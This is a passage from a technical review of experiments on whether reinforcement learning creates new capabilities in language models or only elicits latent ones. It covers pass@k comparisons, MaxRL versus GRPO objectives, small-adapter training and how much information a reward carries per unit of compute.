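That last figure assumes that the trainer knows the reward of every possible answer, but a real trainer knows only the rewards of answers the model has produced. If a run samples a million attempts at the one-in-a-billion problem, there is a 99.9% chance that the base model would produce no correct answer to reinforce. So the penalty limits how far RL can move the model, but sampling often limits it sooner.

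Li and Liu distinguish four regimes by where the desired behaviour sits in the base model. In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, and the training data contains many examples of it. Much training in format, style and instruction-following falls in this regime, where supervised fine-tuning and RL may give similar results.

In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare on a single attempt but appears in a larger sample. RL can make it common, and the benchmark score may jump. Li and Liu warn that people easily mistake such a jump for the creation of a new capability. They also think a fair test of RL here would compare it with fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, because ordinary demonstrations may not contain the rare successes that RL rewards.

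In barrier-crossing discovery, the model must learn a behaviour that requires a chain of unlikely steps, as in long reasoning or complicated tool use. Ordinary sampling almost never completes the chain. Training can still succeed if something changes how the model generates its attempts, such as rewards for intermediate steps or a search that saves promising partial solutions.

The unsupported regime covers behaviours to which the base model assigns zero probability. Demonstrations and rewards have no existing probability to increase, so the model needs new data, more pretraining or a different architecture. An unrestricted softmax gives every output a nonzero probability, so strictly no behaviour falls in this regime, as Li and Liu's remarks about nonzero probabilities imply. The regime makes sense only as the limit in which the probability is too small to matter.

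The probability of a full solution is not enough to distinguish a tail from a barrier. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the base model gets each right one time in a thousand, so it gets all three right one time in a billion. If the trainer can reward only the finished solution, the model needs about a billion attempts to find it once. If the trainer can reward each step, and the model learns it before moving on, finding all three takes about 3,000 attempts. The capability is new by the budget definition in either case, but reaching it takes over 300,000 times as much compute without rewards for individual steps.

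Li and Liu argue that RL deserves credit for creating a capability only as part of a larger system with search, interaction or new information. Their formula doesn't prove this, because it compares the final model with a fixed base model, while the attempts during RL come from the updated model. If that model learns a step on easier problems, it may become more likely to solve harder ones without search or tools. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, and their paper proposes no numerical boundaries between the regimes that would settle it.

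### Reachable solutions and component skills

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests measuring whether a base model can produce complete solutions within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it has mastered the component skills, before RL begins. Qu tests the component skills by giving the model one step at a time and telling it which operation to perform.

If a model has the component skills and already solves some whole problems, RL should amplify the solutions it finds. If it has the skills but almost never produces a full solution, the obstacle is composition, or choosing and chaining the skills. If it has neither, it probably needs other training before RL. If it solves whole problems but fails tests of the component skills, the tests may be faulty, or the model may be using a shortcut that the researcher didn't anticipate.

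Qu tested this on three small language models with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 47210, F gives 72104 and then G gives 02104. Each test problem was a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. Qu fine-tuned several versions of each model on different examples, then trained every version with the same RL procedure of 150 updates, giving a reward only when every step was correct. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after RL, averaged over three RL runs.

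| Examples seen before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed sequences | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

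After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but two of them gained nothing from RL because they never completed a sequence and so never earned a reward. A hundred mixed examples were enough for those two to begin improving with RL.

Gemma is the exception. It solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet RL raised its score to 47.6%. Qu later found in the training logs that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That is at least six successes in 128,000 attempts, or roughly one in 20,000. At that rate, 9,600 attempts on the test problems would most likely produce no successes. RL therefore counts as creating this capability if the model is allowed 64 attempts per problem before RL, but as eliciting it if the model is allowed 100,000.

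The evidence for the other property is weaker. The versions trained on F and 300 mixed sequences scored close to zero on G by itself, but they sometimes used G correctly inside a sequence and improved under RL. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that testing component skills adds any information beyond a count of full solutions. The tasks are also artificial, and real mathematics and programming have no agreed list of component skills.

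### Whether cheap training can only elicit

The argument from a small share of compute depends on the assumption that training with little compute can only bring out capabilities the model already has. Some results seem to support this. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a study presented at NeurIPS 2025, reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters can hardly store a new skill, which suggests that training them gives access to one stored elsewhere in the network.

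Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with RL in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters, and trained 13 numbers that scale fixed random adjustments to its layers. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

Some of that gain may come from the test set-up. Elsewhere, the paper cites a baseline from other researchers in which the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, compared with 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, which is about two thirds of the improvement from training every parameter. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that Llama models needed more trained parameters for the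 same effect.

Training only a few parameters can still take a lot of compute. The GSM8K run made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, or 90,000 rollouts. Generating them required running the whole network, and training on them required backpropagating gradients through its layers. By the counting rules for training, updating 13 parameters instead of all of them saves at most about 2N of the 8N FLOP per token.

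The same small amount of training also has very different effects on different models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. This would be expected if the examples elicited a capability that only the larger model already had.

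Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the difference in bits. They record the model's loss on the correct answer to each example just before it trains on that example, then subtract the finished model's loss on new examples. The total over the training examples is the excess description length, an estimate of how much generally useful information the model absorbed.

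Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.5. One drops to 0.5 after ten examples and stays there, so it absorbs 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples and absorbs about 750 bits. The quick learner probably had the skill already and only needed to find out which skill to use. *Bits That Count* (2026), which applies the measure to several families of models, reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a skill such as multiplication in advance cut the information needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100.

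These results show that elicitation often takes little training. The premise depends on the converse, that any change which takes little training is elicitation, and this doesn't follow. Picking out one possibility in a billion takes log₂(10⁹) bits, or about 30. Thirteen 16-bit parameters can hold 208 bits, in principle enough to single out a behaviour with a base probability of one in 10⁶². A tiny update could therefore create a capability under the budget definition, if training can find the right update.

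Memorisation is a counterexample. The invented model could be trained to answer a particular question with a random 20-digit number. Before training, it has about one chance in 10²⁰ of guessing the number, so it could not give the answer within any realistic budget. If 100 repetitions of a 50-token text are enough to teach it the number, the training takes 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about one two-billionth of the pretraining compute.

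A short stage of training can improve a skill as well as teach a fact such as a number. In 150 updates, Gemma's success rate rose from roughly one in 20,000 to 47.6% on a general procedure that worked on new strings. A narrower version of the premise is still defensible, namely that a short stage of training can add only a limited amount of information. How much a model can do with that information depends on what it already knows.

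### Whether expensive training must create

Using a lot of training compute also doesn't guarantee a gain in capability. If a developer trains a model on questions with randomly assigned answers, the model may use a lot of compute to memorise them all, but it will do no better on new questions. Donoway and colleagues show that the expected excess description length in this case is zero, however much compute the developer uses. Their framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, but RL can waste compute too, since GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every attempt fails.

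In Qu's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B trained separately on F and G and still solved nothing after all 150 RL updates. With 300 mixed sequences added before RL, the same number of updates raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 68 percentage points and that of Gemma, which had little left to learn, by three.

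## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds capability to language models

Researchers usually test whether RL creates capabilities or elicits existing ones by comparing how many problems a base model and its RL-trained version solve with the same number of attempts per problem. The published results conflict, and the tests allow from 16 to 4,096 attempts per problem.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

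Many later papers respond to a result in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, the paper compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. That training started directly from the base models and rewarded only correct final answers. The base and trained models got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

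The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tested two RL-trained models known for strong results on the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Even a lead of nearly 30 points at one attempt disappeared with more attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning, where RL had started from instruction-tuned models.

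RL can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 2% of attempts, and RL raises the success rate to 90% on 60 of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 54%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves about 99 problems and the trained model solves 60. The base model overtakes the trained model at around 46 attempts.

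Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems (those with a success rate below 5%). On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model did so for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Most of the successes seem not to be lucky guesses, although six AIME problems is a very small sample.

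During training, pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 fell, so additional RL compute improved the model on one measure of capability and made it worse on another.

Even if RL can only elicit capability that the base model already has, the six RL algorithms tested did not elicit all of it. The trained models' pass@1 remained far below the base model's pass@256, and the choice of algorithm made little difference. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, known as distillation, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

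ProRL (Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) reported the opposite result, that prolonged RL solved problems the base model never solved. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ProRL's training tasks as a mixture of reasoning puzzles and notes that pass@k improved on a reasoning task held out from training. Because ProRL differs from the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested in both its tasks and its length of training, comparing them can't show that the extra compute caused the different results. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also cites two other positive results. Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn new skills through RL by composing old ones, and Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that pass@k improved particularly on tasks that are rare in pretraining text.

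### What changes in the model and its answers

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how a model's internal activity changes during RL. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable. They trained one autoencoder on the base model and all its RL checkpoints together so that they could follow the same features over time. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only about ten features changed substantially. Those that RL strengthened mostly corresponded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markup around formulas.

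Much of the early improvement was in how the model formatted its answers. Du and colleagues scored each answer strictly, requiring it to be correct and in the right format, and leniently, ignoring the format. When they added the strengthened features to the base model's activations without training it, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the level after RL (17.5%), while lenient accuracy changed much less.

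They also took 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after RL training. They then sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the base model, which solved all 29 at least once. On these problems, RL plainly elicited capability that the base model already had. But the base model succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts at them, so we can infer little from this result about problems that a base model almost always fails.

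About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, but longer training did improve the reasoning somewhat. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps after Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had apparently stopped improving, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They ran the 64-attempt test only on the other model, so it is unknown whether the base model could already solve those extra problems. The first few steps mostly changed the formatting and the later ones did more for the reasoning, so the effect of an RL step varies even within one model.

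Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced the gain from RL to particular tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 460 steps, after removing training problems that duplicated the 2022 and 2023 AIME. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then ran both models together, using the RL-trained model's choice where the models' most likely next tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else.

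The hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain, although the RL-trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. Responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per response, which is more than the title's "a few decisions" suggests. The opening word alone had a large effect, as forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", which the RL-trained model habitually did, raised its score to 13.2%.

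The experiment shows that the effect of RL is concentrated in a small part of the text, which could mean that RL drew out an ability the base model already had or that it created a new one. When the program used the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, the score reached only 14.7%. The rest of the gain depended on choices that the RL-trained model supplied.

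Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gain by sharpening the base model, which makes whole answers that were already likely even more likely. This added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, but brought no consistent improvement on the AIME. This may be partly because the sampling method more often produced repetitive text or no final answer. Sharpening also differs from elicitation, because it favours answers that are already likely, whereas RL can favour unlikely ones if they earn rewards.

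At 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL-trained model 61.4%. So it is possible to keep nearly all the accuracy that RL brings while losing less variety. Both made the same number of attempts, but they didn't use equal compute, because the hybrid runs two models at every token. Comparisons with base models have a similar problem. In this experiment, the base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens and the RL-trained model's 6,504, so the base model could have made about twice as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

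### Changing the objective

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss of coverage (the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts) to the objective that RL maximises. Ordinary RL maximises the average of p, the success rate on each problem, so raising p from 1% to 2% on one problem counts as much as raising it from 98% to 99% on another. The paper proposes maximising the average of ln p instead, under which the first improvement counts for 0.69 and the second for 0.01.

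The connection with pass@k comes from writing the logarithm as a series:

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

In the expansion of ln p, each (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, or 1 − pass@k. Maximising ln p therefore improves pass@k for every k, with weight 1/k, while ordinary RL improves only pass@1. A trainer that makes N attempts at a problem can estimate roughly the first N terms. MaxRL does this by dividing each adjusted score by the group's average score, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 passes, its score becomes 3.9 under GRPO and 15 under MaxRL.

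GRPO's weighting falls between those of the two objectives on hard problems, but it also gives extra weight to very easy ones. Its weight on a change in p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the same at p = 99% as at p = 1%. The paper conjectures that this contributes to the loss of coverage when the training set contains many easy problems.

With small models, the choice of objective made a large difference. One test used SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, trained on GSM8K with 1,500 updates and about 49 million rollouts. Another used a 3-million-parameter model, trained to find paths through mazes with 20,000 updates and about 82 million rollouts. Within each task, both objectives used the same number of rollouts. Scores are percentages, and the largest k was 1,024 for GSM8K and 256 for the mazes.

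| Task and objective | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GRPO | 29.3 | 40.1 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| GSM8K, MaxRL | 33.2 | 60.3 | 75.0 | 83.4 |
| Mazes, GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 |
| Mazes, MaxRL | 84.4 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 94.3 |

On GSM8K, the two models' scores are four points apart with one attempt and almost 35 points apart with 1,024 attempts. Counting rollouts would not have indicated that the gap widens with more attempts.

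The paper also trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, for 1,000 updates with 16 attempts per problem. MaxRL improved coverage over both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons. The 4-billion-parameter versions made 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. The base model solved 23. GRPO also solved 23, including one that the base model missed, but it missed one that the base model solved. MaxRL solved every problem that either of them had solved and three more, for a total of 27.

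Those three problems are weak evidence of a new capability. MaxRL produced 15 correct answers to them in 12,288 attempts. Guessing uniformly among the thousand possible answers would have produced about 12, so it is hard to tell without checking the reasoning whether the 15 were more than lucky guesses. Even if the reasoning was sound in all 15, a success rate of about one in 800 is far from the reliable success that creation requires.

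As further evidence, the paper reports that these 15 solutions had higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own wrong answers. Perplexity is e raised to the model's average loss per token, so it is high for text to which the model assigns low probability. But a model's own output usually has low perplexity, so MaxRL's solutions to problems that the base model could solve would have made a better comparison.

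Yue and colleagues had used perplexity to argue the opposite, that the reasoning of RL-trained models already lies within the base model's range. Their argument is also inconclusive, because a particular 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of only 1.1 still has a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹. The relevant quantity is the combined probability of all correct solutions, which pass@k estimates directly.

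### Models that search for information

Zhai and colleagues suspected that the answer would differ for models that use tools. They used GRPO, an RL method, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that required searching a small set of documents. The model made eight attempts at each question in each of ten passes, or 16,000 rollouts in all. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on worked examples for the same 200 questions. Each version then made 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt.

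The three kinds of test had 100 problems each. On mathematics without tools, which the training did not cover, RL gained three problems and lost three. It gained five and lost one both on questions that needed two independent searches and on questions where the second search depended on the result of the first. Zhai and colleagues call the gain on independent searches small and the gain on dependent ones substantial, but both are four problems, from 82 to 86 and from 77 to 81 respectively.

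These numbers are small. If each of the six changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. For both kinds of search question together, a split at least as uneven as ten gains to two losses would occur about 4% of the time. The evidence that RL and fine-tuning differ is stronger. On the dependent searches, the RL-trained model solved nine problems that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

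The paper's analysis of what changed suggests elicitation more than its headline does. RL shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, and most of the improvement came from how it reasoned with the information it found. Even so, using better strategies more often can let the model solve a problem within 64 attempts that was previously just out of reach.

*KARL* (2026), a paper from Databricks, reports larger gains from RL on a search agent built on the model GLM 4.5 Air. One version learned to write reports from biomedical abstracts. Its average score, which depends on how many required facts its reports contain, rose from 66 to 85 over three rounds of training. The best score among k attempts rose at every k up to 16. After the third round, the best of two attempts scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model.

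Another version learned to identify people and things that match a list of clues. It was tested on questions that were excluded from training and that the original model had failed 16 times out of 16. It solved 37% of them at least once in 16 attempts, which the paper presents as direct evidence of new capability. But if the original model had a 3% chance of solving each of these questions on any attempt, it would have a 61% chance of failing 16 times in a row and a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16. Retesting the original model could then have produced much the same figure. The rise at every k is harder to explain this way.

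RL seems to have taught the agent mainly which information to keep. In long searches, the agent must periodically summarise what it has found to make room for more. In a further test, Databricks kept the original model for searching but had the trained version write the summaries, and accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. With the roles reversed, accuracy rose only to 46%.

### RL on partly trained models

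Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked whether the loss of coverage depends on what happens before RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to intermediate checkpoints until scores levelled off. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose. When they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on one worked solution per problem, RL still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

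Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the narrowing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found narrowing in mathematics models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL. The results may differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while many of the reversals Yue and colleagues saw took more attempts than that. Another possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining data already contains text resembling fine-tuning examples. A weakness of the early results is that the reported scores leave out runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens in which RL failed to improve the model at all.

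Learning from other people's solutions could also widen coverage. When the fine-tuning data contained about 23 solutions to each problem instead of one, fine-tuning alone beat RL with 8 and 32 attempts per problem.

RL helped less on the harder MATH benchmark, and Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of increasing the gain. Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text took four times the compute and produced a better base model, but did not substantially increase the gain from RL. Training the original model on another 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, took 20% more compute and made the gain much larger. The gain from RL therefore depends on earlier training, but the amount of pretraining compute does not predict it well.

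### Why the results differ

If a base model fails a problem in all n attempts, its true success rate on that problem could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the 95% confidence level. The table applies this bound to the tests that compare coverage before and after RL.

| Experiment | Task | Attempts | Base success rate still plausible after zero successes | Coverage after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
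| *KARL* | Searching documents | 16 | 17% | Higher |
| Bansal and colleagues | GSM8K | 32 | 9% | Higher, but RL lowered it after fine-tuning |
| Zhai and colleagues | Searching documents | 64 | 4.6% | Slightly higher |
| Yue and colleagues | Mathematics and other reasoning | 256 | 1.2% | Lower |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, GRPO | 2025 AIME | 4,096 | 0.07% | Unchanged |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, MaxRL | 2025 AIME | 4,096 | 0.07% | Higher |

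Most of the positive results come from tests with few attempts, and some might disappear with more, as the early leads of RL-trained models did in the tests by Yue and colleagues. But GRPO and MaxRL gave very different results at the same k and with the same number of rollouts, so the objective caused that difference, not the limit on attempts.

If the base model already solves nearly every problem within the limit, as with the 29 GSM8K problems, RL has no room to add coverage. If the model never succeeds during training, RL has nothing to reinforce. New coverage is most likely on problems that the base model solves too rarely to succeed within the test's limit, but often enough to succeed during training.

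Training can also involve many more attempts per problem than the test does, as it did with Gemma in Qu's experiment. The SmolLM2 run made about 6,400 attempts per training problem, so RL could find and reinforce solutions too rare to show up in the test's 64 attempts.

Longer training has no consistent effect on coverage. Coverage widened with longer training in ProRL and over KARL's three rounds, but narrowed in the models that Yue and colleagues followed. In the SmolLM2 run, GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 of the 50 passes over the same problems, and its coverage fell substantially with further training. The variety of the tasks probably matters. A model that keeps seeing the same problems can raise its reward by settling on one way of solving each, while new puzzles or searches may keep requiring different approaches.

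Contamination can bias the results in either direction. If a base model saw test problems during pretraining, it may eventually recall the answers, and RL that draws out those answers will seem to have elicited a skill. If the RL data contains test problems, memorised answers will look like new capability. Du and colleagues also cite work by Shao and colleagues (2026) in which even spurious rewards raised accuracy by bringing out habits from pretraining. Experiments that use newly generated mazes or a 3-million-parameter model trained from scratch largely avoid contamination, but they are very different from the tasks people want language models to do.

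### Varying RL compute alone

To measure how much capability RL compute adds, researchers would need to vary the compute while keeping the base model, tasks, data and objective fixed. At each compute level, they would count the problems that the trained model solves but the base model fails to solve in a large, fixed number of attempts. None of the experiments described here does all of this.

Yue and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of training compute on coverage: they tracked pass@256 during training, and coverage fell as compute rose. In KARL, coverage rose with each round, but Databricks also used the improved agent to create new training questions, so the data changed along with the compute. Du and colleagues extended the training by 2,000 steps but measured accuracy, not coverage. Bansal and colleagues increased the number of rollouts per problem and found no change in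 the final result.

The maze experiments vary compute most cleanly. One set of runs kept the number of updates at 9,000 and varied the attempts per maze from 4 to 128. All the methods ended above the starting model. MaxRL with 4 attempts had better pass@k at every k tested than RLOO, a simpler RL method, with 128. MaxRL with 16 attempts beat GRPO with 128. In the terms that Davidson and colleagues use, switching to MaxRL's objective was worth more than a 32-fold increase in attempts for RLOO and more than an 8-fold increase for GRPO. However, extra attempts also change MaxRL's objective, because they add terms of the series. The results give only average pass@k, so they don't show how many mazes became solvable that the starting model could not solve.

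The maze experiments also used nearly all their compute for RL. The supervised stage before it used 48,000 examples, while even the smallest RL run generated about 9 million rollouts. GRPO and RLOO still ended with almost no gap between pass@1 and pass@k, which means further attempts solved hardly any additional mazes.

The compute required may be one reason why a full experiment is hard to find. For the invented model with 100 billion parameters, screening 1,000 problems with 10,000 attempts each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is two and a half times the compute of the whole invented RL stage, and the trained models would still need to be tested.

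## How much information a reward carries per unit of compute

The claim that a training stage using little compute can teach a model only a little depends on a limit to how much a model can learn per unit of compute. One possible limit, from information theory, is the number of bits in the training signal. A pass/fail reward provides far fewer bits than pretraining text does. If bits per FLOP determine how fast a model learns, RL is thousands of times less productive than pretraining, and even a large amount of RL compute adds little capability.

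### From bits per token to bits per FLOP

An outcome to which the model gave probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so unlikely outcomes carry more. Toby Ord applied this to training in his October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The next token carries about 16 bits if the model gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000. It carries about 11 bits if the model's predictions account for how common each token is, and about 3 if they also account for the preceding text. Ord takes 3 bits as typical for most of pretraining.

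A pass/fail reward gives at most 1 bit for a whole rollout. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem at release, and a later version used 23,000. Ord therefore assumes a rollout length of 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens per attempt.

In the hypothetical run, the model has 100 billion parameters, so pretraining takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Generating a 10,000-token rollout and training on it takes 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

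Pretraining: 3 / (6 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁻¹² bits per FLOP

RL: at most 1 / (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits per FLOP

Pretraining supplies 40,000 times as much information per unit of compute as reinforcement learning (RL). With rollouts of a million tokens, it would supply 4 million times as much. Over the whole run, pretraining supplies 3 × 10¹³ bits, and the million RL rollouts supply at most 10⁶ bits.

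The information a reward carries per unit of compute can also fall during RL training, because models often learn to write longer answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from about 500 tokens per answer to about 9,000, which cuts the maximum information per token by a factor of 18. If answers keep lengthening at a steady rate, 100 times the compute produces only about ten times as many rollouts.

### The success rate

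One bit per rollout is also the best case. A pass/fail result carries a full bit only if the model passes half the time. At any other success rate p, the average is the binary entropy:

H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

Supervised training shows the model the right answer, or label, which carries log₂(1/p) bits. The table assumes an answer of a single token.

| Success rate | Bits from the label | Average bits from pass/fail |
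|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand attempts give about 11 bits. The one expected pass carries 10 of them, and the 999 failures together carry the rest. So a rare success carries much more than 1 bit, but the model has to produce it first. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of producing a particular token at least once.

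On average, a label never carries less information than a pass/fail result, although the last row seems to show otherwise. The columns aren't comparable in that row, because the label column gives the surprise of one event while the other averages over passes and failures. Suppose a model gives four possible answers probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and these match how often each is right. Seeing the right answer is then worth 1.36 bits on average, and learning whether one sampled answer is right is worth 0.76 bits.

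Low success rates matter more the longer training spends at them. By the idealised scaling formula used earlier, a model leaves the lowest rates fairly quickly. For answers of 100 tokens, the first tenfold increase in compute raises the success rate about 20-fold, and the fourth raises it only about threefold. This casts doubt on one version of the argument, which assumes that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes the same amount of compute. Under that assumption, a model that starts at one in 100,000 would spend four fifths of its compute below 10%.

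RL on language models mostly avoids this region anyway, because it starts from a pretrained model and developers can choose problems that the model sometimes solves. Pretraining has by then paid for the part of the climb where rewards carry almost no information. (Game-playing systems trained by self-play also had much denser training targets than a single pass or fail.)

### What small adapters show

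If RL supplies few bits, a small number of parameters should be able to store them all. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, written by John Schulman in September 2025, tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model's original parameters and adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to each parameter matrix. The smallest standard version, rank 1, has about 3 million trainable parameters on Llama 3.1 8B.

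In RL on MATH and GSM8K, training only a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters. Schulman chose Llama because Qwen's mathematical pretraining data would have made it harder to tell what RL added. In supervised fine-tuning, however, low-rank runs fell behind once the adapter reached its capacity.

Schulman had expected the RL result based on a count of the bits of information that rewards supply. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at 1 bit per attempt it supplied about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 5.3 million rollouts, which is 5.3 million bits by the same count.

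His proof treats each rollout as a message about an unknown reward function. The update from a rollout is a direction multiplied by a score. The direction is the parameter change that would make the rollout more likely, and the trainer can calculate it without knowing the reward. Only the score depends on the reward. If the score can take B different values, the update reveals at most log₂ B bits about the reward function, however many parameters it changes.

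Researchers argued about the claim, partly over whether an update with billions of components must carry more than one bit. The update does contain more information in total, but the extra information is about what the model wrote, which is not by itself evidence of what earns a reward.

For problems with one right answer, 1 bit per attempt is an overestimate. The 32 passes and failures can show only which of the answers tried was right, or that none was, so there are at most 33 possibilities, or about 5 bits per problem. The MATH run would then have supplied no more than about 50,000 bits.

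The experiment is a weak test of these numbers. At 2 bits per parameter, a storage estimate that Schulman cites, the rank-1 adapter can hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times what he thinks the MATH run supplied. The adapter would still have had room if RL had supplied ten times as much information as he calculated.

Morris and colleagues set a much tighter limit by using RL to train only 13 parameters, which can store 208 bits. The run's 90,000 rollouts could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. With 120 trained parameters, or 1,920 bits, the model got 95% of the available improvement. Even allowing for the doubts about Qwen's starting score, most of the gain on this test needed far less information than the rewards could have carried.

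Thinking Machines describes its figure as an upper bound, but the bound may apply only to policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. An algorithm that also trains the model to predict what its environment will do next could get much more information from each attempt.

### What pretraining keeps

Pretraining's 3 bits per token are also an upper bound, because they include the irreducible part of the loss. A digit in a stranger's phone number, for example, adds to the count even if the model learns nothing from it that helps later.

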